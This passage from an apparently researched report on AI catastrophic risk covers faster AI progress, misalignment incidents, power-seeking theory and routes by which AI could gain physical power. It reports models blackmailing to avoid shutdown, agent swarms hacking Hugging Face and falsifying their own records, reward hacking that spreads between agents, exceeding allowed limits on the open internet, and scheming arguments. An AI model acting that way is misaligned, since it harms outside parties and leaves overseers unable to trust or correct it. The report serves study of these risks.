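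Davidson does not think it rules out a shortage that appears later. In the example with an elasticity of 0.8, for instance, the first tripling of output would look easy, but a tenfold increase would be almost out of reach. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but progress after that point could still accelerate or fade. He expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even if it fades, and thinks the world cannot handle that.

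### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's report. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. When the group published it in April 2025, its members thought 2027 was the most likely year for this to happen, but their median dates were somewhat later.

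*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. By April, though, their forecast dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

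Much of that change came from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In April the group thought this figure was doubling about every four months. In November METR put the doubling time on its mainly software tasks at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. Time horizons measure ability at separate tasks, not how much faster a company's research goes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August they therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their forecast timelines became slightly shorter.

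The revision in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. AI researchers would meet this standard if a company did better with them alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

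The group deserves credit for publishing its forecasts and checking them. Its record also shows how much such dates depend on the latest evidence. The newest forecast depends largely on one assessment of one company, which includes a guess the public cannot check about AI's share of the speed-up. The forecasters wrote it quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Davidson accepts the same evidence but is less confident than they are about an explosion.

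### What would show that an explosion had begun

A company's progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year on the company's index, which implies that they gained about 15 a year before the speed-up. If a one-time improvement such as reasoning training caused the change, the yearly gain should stay near 29 as long as compute and staff keep growing at their usual rates. If AI is sustaining the acceleration, the yearly gain should increase clearly next year and again the year after, by more than the extra compute and staff can explain.

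Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the tests behind the index, so a real acceleration could appear in it as a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. With these figures, outsiders could subtract the effect of new chips and staff, and estimate whether each improvement in AI now raises research productivity by more than the 15% threshold. If companies also reported generation times, as Ord wants, outsiders could tell whether a shortage of compute had started to slow progress. This would be the case if research labour kept multiplying but software improved no faster than before.

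## Whether advanced AI would pursue aims its makers did not intend

Faster AI research would be much less worrying if the resulting systems reliably did what their makers wanted. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend, even if it is neither hostile nor conscious. Developers have already seen many small cases of misalignment. People disagree about how to interpret them and whether the same causes would lead to far worse behavior in a more capable system.

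### How unintended aims arise

Developers train AI systems to earn a high score, but the score only stands in for what the developers want. A system can sometimes earn a high score without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the AI still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

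An AI can learn an unintended aim even when its training score measures the right thing, because different aims may earn the same score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI on a game in which the player has to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It was still good at getting over obstacles, but it used that skill for a different aim, which no training score could have revealed.

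A model's good behaviour can also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they could read that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control what the model believed. The result fits MIRI's warning that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour outside them.

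### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, and the instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this flaw is useless for 30% to 40% of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined these exchanges, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

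OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. The researchers had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, but had no time to check the results carefully. By this rough count, 97 hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked, 66 wanted access or infrastructure that the group could share, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

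Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents did not need the attack to get full marks, because they had already worked out the secret codes. They believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any code they had not obtained in the approved way, but OpenAI ran no such check.

Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. The findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material, could not question the main model involved, and did not study how its training had led to this behaviour.

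### Single models on the open internet

Anthropic reported in September that Claude models, with no group to follow, had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during four hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

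Mythos 5 kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To find out whether this explained its behaviour, Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the episode, with clearer signs that the internet was real. It admitted more often that it might do harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic had at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

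A later test produced similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of those runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes much less serious cases. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools, and submitted a form they should have left alone. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

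While inventing practice tasks on random web pages and carrying them out, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Nobody had asked the model to deceive the police, but it lacked the ordinary judgement that would have led most people to leave the form alone.

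### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. More than 20,000 agents received programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass was to write code that tricked it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The results below come from separate experiments.

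| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

When the instructions included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without having seen another agent do it. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating, but 82% of agents still cheated if the record already showed an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often outbreaks of cheating begin in ordinary work.

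AI agents can start cheating even when researchers haven't planted a way to cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group in 27 minutes, and the agents used it to get credit for all 34 remaining problems. Agents may have cheated similarly on public websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, which researchers believe were OpenAI's, traded answers to a timed test on a wiki. Volunteers later found likely activity of this kind on at least 14 sites.

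### Early power-seeking or shortcuts?

Some of this looks like the beginning of power-seeking. The Hugging Face agents gathered access that nobody had given them, divided up the work and gave one another orders. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some successful falsification, all of it minor. Access seemed useful for getting a good score, so the agents could have sought it without wanting power for its own sake. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, since it holds that agents will seek whatever helps them achieve their goals.

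But the agents may have been taking shortcuts. Training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and the agents could not finish these honestly. Nearly all the falsification was meant to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared above all about its own survival would be unlikely to do this. In its four incidents, Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

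The evidence fits shortcuts better than fixed aims. If Vaid's agents had a fixed aim of their own, one sentence in the instructions should not have changed their cheating rate so much. An agent would give better evidence of a lasting aim if it kept its access after its task ended, or resisted being switched off when no score depended on staying on. Anthropic has described some cases that point that way, in which models disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human coworker. It collected these cases as examples for developers to build tests from, so they do not show how common such behaviour is.

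An unintended aim can be dangerous even if it does not last. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to go wrong too. A large group could therefore suddenly start misbehaving, even if none of its members had been hiding anything beforehand. Shortcuts could also become more harmful as tasks get longer, which is why Hubinger worries about training AI to run companies.

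Learning to take shortcuts can also make a model misbehave beyond the task itself. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model learned to cheat in real coding environments. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of system it was, as well as how to pass the tests.

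### Whether training can fix the problem

Models differ widely in how readily they cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents based on three OpenAI models saw a record containing zero, one or three accepted cheats.

| Model | Cheated after seeing none | Cheated after seeing one | Cheated after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

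Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw in 84 cases that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the blackmail threats to online stories about hostile AI and says newer models no longer make them.

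So developers' choices make a large difference to the faults that they know how to measure. Rankings can change with the test, though. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Low rates also add up. If each of 256 agents independently had a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is

1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%

If cheating spreads as it did in Vaid's experiments, one cheat could be enough to start an outbreak.

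Developers can also miss a fault they did not think to test for. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, so its pre-release tests did not show how Mythos 5 would behave in one. The improvement in its newer models is also hard to interpret, because they did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, and the recreated incident was in fact a simulation.

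Tests before release also don't cover models that a company doesn't release. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production.

### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

Today's incidents cannot show what aims a superintelligence would pursue, so the pessimistic argument also relies on theory. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) expressed instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes first, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten.

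Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that results like this do not show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. In the example, power only means having more options. People who save money and avoid prison also keep their options open, but very few of them try to overthrow the government. An argument for catastrophe must also show that an AI would keep gathering power long after it had enough for its task, and would accept any harm to others.

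In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, protect its present desires and keep more choices open for later, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. Random desires are as likely to favour a world where the agent has few resources as one where it has many. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he did find give, at best, weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

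Defenders of the theory can answer that two of these tendencies are already worrying, because an agent that protects its desires and keeps its options open has a reason to resist correction and shutdown. They can also say that nobody will build an AI with random desires. Companies train agents to finish long, difficult projects, for which money, compute and access are useful. The Hugging Face attack supports a modest version of this reply, since most of the 100 agents apparently sought more general access, whatever their task was. But training can instil limits along with goals. The agent that vetoed the email accepted hacking as a means to its end but still refused to deceive a person. Instrumental convergence therefore seems sound in predicting that capable agents will seek extra resources when something blocks them, but its prediction that they would take over remains unproven.

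Another argument is that many possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training. A system that sincerely wants to help would do so, but so would one with almost any other long-term aim, if it was waiting until later to pursue that aim. Since there are so many more aims of the second kind, training seems likely to produce one of them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith did not find this argument decisive, but partly because of it he estimated about a 25% chance that advanced systems trained with ordinary methods would scheme in this way.

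Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never work. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now has to label ten new pictures. There are 1,024 (2^10) ways to label them, and only one is completely right. If training were equally likely to produce any network that fits the old pictures, the network would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right. Real networks do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

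Hubinger replied that this refutes only a crude way of counting. He would count the ways a network could implement each solution, which gives simple solutions more weight and correctly predicts that networks can handle new images. Scheming might still be the more likely result, because a very simple long-term aim could be enough to motivate good behaviour in training. His version of the argument survives the objection but doesn't show how likely scheming is, since nobody knows whether training would more easily find sincere helpfulness or a simple aim plus pretence. Neither counting goals nor refuting the count therefore gives a good reason to expect scheming by default or to rule it out.

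### Passing aims on to successors

Misalignment matters more once AI systems do AI research, because they then help decide what the next systems learn by writing training data, designing rewards and grading answers. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use this position to poison its successor. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a misaligned model could likewise make a model trained on them misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

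A successor could therefore inherit a fault that the system training it never planned to pass on. If an AI grader accepts cheating, the next model learns that cheating works. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had produced training data for commercial models, but they did see agents near the end of their runs pass notes and unfinished projects to newer ones. Written notes alone may pass on bad habits only weakly, though. When Vaid gave each fresh agent only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

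An AI system that tried to pass on its aims would face its own alignment problem. If people cannot reliably instil an aim in a neural network, a slightly superhuman AI might not manage it either, and might hold back from building a stronger system that it could not control. The owl experiment makes this less reassuring, because the trait passed to a close copy without anyone working out how to instil it. The trait did not pass between models that had started from different base networks, which supports the Cooperative AI Foundation's advice to monitor agents with models from a different family.

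Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also searched its training data and its commercial models as far back as the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning, but found no definitive cause. If AI-led research reduced the time between generations from months to weeks, a fault like this could persist through several generations before anyone found its source.

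## Whether superhuman intelligence would bring power over the physical world

A misaligned AI can do lasting harm only if it can affect things outside the computers it runs on. A software intelligence explosion might make a system far more intelligent than any person within months, but it would still be a program on servers whose owners could cut the power. MIRI expects such a system to find a way to defeat humanity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power comes from access and tools, which people can withhold. Who is right depends on how much a system could do through an internet connection and how long it would need people to keep its hardware running.

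### Breaking into computers

Hacking is the route to power over the physical world with the most evidence behind it, and an AI can do it without a body. Computers control money, communications and much physical equipment, so a system that broke into enough of them could use these to do other things.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of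 compute. However, no security team was watching the network, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

Criminals are using weaker tools successfully. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks the tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes largely automated attacks since at least October on several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Its title is misleading because, following an executive order, the FBI now has to write "super intelligence"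 when it means AI, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

AI has also helped to find previously unknown weaknesses. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they could affect every system that relies on it, whereas an ordinary software bug affects one program. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. They have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much an attacker could do with them.

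None of these cases shows an AI keeping control of stolen computers while people try to remove it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can get out of a test environment, but not that they could survive for long afterwards. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, whose owners may notice that something is using them. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might still form lasting networks outside their operators' control.

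### Working through people

A system without robots could get people to act for it, but there is much less evidence about this than about hacking. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of important decision-makers as a danger but cite no case of an AI succeeding at it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better at persuasion than trained people. The false homicide tip shows that a model can send the police a message they have to deal with, which is very far from recruiting helpers for a takeover.

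Paying people would take less skill than persuading them. A contractor who gets normal wages for an ordinary-looking job doesn't need to know who the client is or what the job is for. The system would need money and a plan it could divide into harmless-looking parts. It would also have to keep the whole plan secret, which gets harder with every person who joins.

An AI could also gain power without deceiving anyone, if companies and armies came to depend on it. AI does not yet run businesses well. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, compares Claude running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand. But AI companies already rely on AI to write most of their code, and Binder expects automated armies to need ever fewer soldiers. If AI ran an army's communications, supplies and weapons, a coup would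 need far fewer willing soldiers, and a misaligned AI would already control the weapons. This route is slow, and people can refuse to hand over control at any stage. Once they have handed it over, however, switching the system off would also disable their own army.

### Attack and defence

AI could help create a dangerous pathogen, either on a person's orders or for reasons of its own. Chan and colleagues treat this as a risk that faster AI progress would bring forward. Besides knowledge, an attacker would need materials and skilled laboratory work. Slow and unreliable feedback would also hinder an attacker, as it does medical researchers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack on a cipher, by contrast, is easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. This helps explain why AI has come further in breaking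 codes than in biology.

If someone did release a pathogen, though, defenders would be at a serious disadvantage. Suppose 100 people are infected with a new virus and the number doubles every four days. If nothing slowed the spread, about 100 million people would be infected after 80 days. Regulators first authorised an mRNA vaccine for COVID almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Even if AI designed a vaccine on the first day, people could hardly test it and then make and give enough doses in 80 days. Defences prepared in advance, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, avoid much of this delay.

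Defenders can copy a software fix as quickly as attackers can copy an attack, and they can use the best models first. Genewein and colleagues note that AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, checked them and drafted repairs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. The discovery affected no system in use, so it helped defenders more than attackers.

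Installing fixes takes much longer than writing them. Replacements already exist for the cryptography with the newly found flaws, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which had originally planned to take several years to move all their own systems over, will still need until the first half of 2027. A hospital with old equipment and few technicians will probably take longer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to strengthen their defences. The autumn attacks exploited known weaknesses. Defence in computing could therefore keep pace with attack, but only where organisations act on what AI finds.

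### What an AI would still need from people

An AI that defeated humanity would still run on hardware that wears out. It would need electricity, cooling and eventually new chips. Chip plants need pure chemicals, precise machines and spare parts from many other factories, and people work at all of them. If the AI killed those people before it could replace them, its computers would eventually stop. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and thinking faster does not make cells grow or concrete set more quickly.

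Very few robots exist that could replace people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Production was doubling every six months, but the numbers were so small that the trend is unreliable. Robot control is improving faster than the supply of robots. Binder reports that language models can run robot arms and fly drones, and that other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These tasks are still much easier than repairing a power plant.

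Even if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027 and everyone wanted them, new factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually at least two years elsewhere. Robots also need precision gears to turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement, and the world now makes enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. In this scenario, Denain and Rivière think production of five to ten million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Ten million is about 0.3% of the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, or around 1% if each robot worked day and night. They assume ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, so a superintelligence might well do better.

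This dependence on people makes a sudden extermination less likely, because a system that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive and working. The story of Sable is consistent with this, since survivors keep working for the AI after the pandemic. However, this dependence would not make people safe. A patient system could behave well while its owners built robots that made human workers unnecessary. The dependence also would not restrain a system that misjudged how much it needed people or had no interest in continuing to run, and it would not stop a person from using AI to make a pathogen.

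### How fast automated industry could grow

The need for people would end sooner if robots built the factories that built more robots. Rapid growth in physical production caused by this feedback loop is called an industrial explosion. Factories today cannot grow this way because a company that doubles its machines must also find workers to run them, whereas an automated economy could build robots to do that work.

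Binder uses American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machinery it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to build an aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Binder adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, and assumes that all output goes into building more capacity. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which every industry could expand without running short of supplies from the others.

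Physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. The cost of robots hardly changes this estimate because it would be a small part of total costs. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of running day and night. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. If it used no fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years.

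This calculation is cautious in assuming no new technology and in using production methods from 2017, which companies designed around human workers. But it also assumes that AI can already do any human job, including controlling robots, and that owners want to expand as fast as they can. Binder thinks a few tasks that only people could do would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

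The yearly doubling also applies only to an economy that is already automated. Before that, Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. So even on his figures, a system that became superintelligent within months would depend on human industry for years, unless it invented a much faster way to build things.

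Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers that possibility. AI could first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year, close to Binder's estimate. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would impose. Living cells show that very fast copying is possible, but nobody knows how to build general-purpose factories that work this way, or how many slow experiments it would take to learn. People who expect that an AI could do without humans almost immediately are relying mainly on this unproven technology.

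### What a decisive lead requires

A country, a company or an AI could in principle gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. How much a head start is worth depends on how fast the leader is growing. If two rivals grow at the same rate, the one that started earlier has an advantage in production of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time of output | Advantage from a four-month lead | Advantage from a two-year lead |
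|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | about 17 million times |

A four-month lead would therefore matter little at Binder's pace but a great deal if output doubled every month. The last figure in the table is unrealistic because land and materials would run short first.

Greater production is not always enough to win, because a country with a quarter of its rival's factories could still use nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without overcoming their nuclear deterrent, from a "strategic monopoly", which would give it complete control over them. A monopoly might require finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or building a missile defence that rivals could not get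 through. The paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. That example supports the idea that a small force can win, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

The leader would also have to hide its progress or protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatened to give one state a monopoly, by disrupting its training runs or even damaging its data centres. An industrial explosion would give these rivals more warning than a software intelligence explosion. A company with better software looks the same from outside, so it could hide its progress for some time, but it could not easily hide thousands of new factories and power plants. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would have the most trouble hiding an industrial expansion, since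 it would begin with no territory or factories of its own.

Rivals might also catch up. The best public evidence of how quickly comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind the best closed models on average. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that by 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in hacking, of six to seven months. These short gaps make it hard for one company to keep a monopoly on what it has already released. They also limit how long defenders have to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a model that finds them too.

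These figures compare only publicly available models. The gap to the models that companies keep for their own research could be much larger. Competitors can study a released model's answers and train their own models on them, which they can't do with an unreleased model. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems during a software intelligence explosion might therefore extend its lead just when it mattered most. But that lead would be only in software, and the leader would have to turn it into control of weapons or industry before its rivals caught up or intervened.

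## The range of bad outcomes, from recoverable disasters to extinction

Many of the disasters people fear from AI don't require the kind of large lead that could end in a takeover. Sotala (2018) argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that an AI system that could not overpower everyone might still have what he calls a major strategic advantage, enough capability to do catastrophic harm. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sorted dozens of scenarios by how powerful AI is when they happen, and found that different catastrophes dominate at each level. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted scenarios by responsibility, meaning whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they intend it.

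The table below combines the cause of each outcome with the chance of recovering from it.

| Outcome | Main cause | Needs a fast takeoff? | Needs misaligned AI? | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large attack or accident | Criminals, terrorists, states or faulty AI | No | Not for an attack | Usually |
| War over AI | Rival governments | No, but speed adds to the fear | No | Probably, though a nuclear war would leave far less to rebuild from |
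| Seizure of power by a small group | People commanding obedient AI | No, but speed helps the plotters | No | Perhaps not |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition between companies and between states | No | No | Less and less as it goes on |
| AI takeover that leaves survivors | Misaligned AI | No, but speed helps the AI | Yes | Probably not |
| Extinction | Misaligned AI, or people using weapons that AI designed | No | Usually | No |
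| Suffering on a vast scale | Whoever or whatever holds lasting control | No | No | Not while that control lasts |

Any of these outcomes could happen even if takeoff were slow, though people would have more time to notice the danger and respond.

### Disasters from which people could recover

Someone might use AI to release a pathogen or shut down a country's power grid, or a large group of AI agents might wreck essential systems while carrying out an ordinary task. People could recover if enough of them survived and the survivors could still produce food and energy and switch off the AI involved. Even a disaster that killed 99% of the world's population would leave about 80 million people alive.

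Misuse can also do permanent damage. In *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, researchers ask an advanced model to describe the most dangerous thing it could do. It describes a plan for making "mirror life", an organism built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such an organism would probably destroy the biosphere. A terrorist who obtained the plan could cause human extinction with the help of an AI that only followed instructions.

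Several recoverable disasters might also add up to an irrecoverable one. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights gradually weaken society until it collapses. For that to happen, the damage must accumulate faster than people can repair it. Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only effects that make matters worse. A serious cyberattack, for example, could also persuade governments and companies to improve their defences.

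### War over a rival's lead

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

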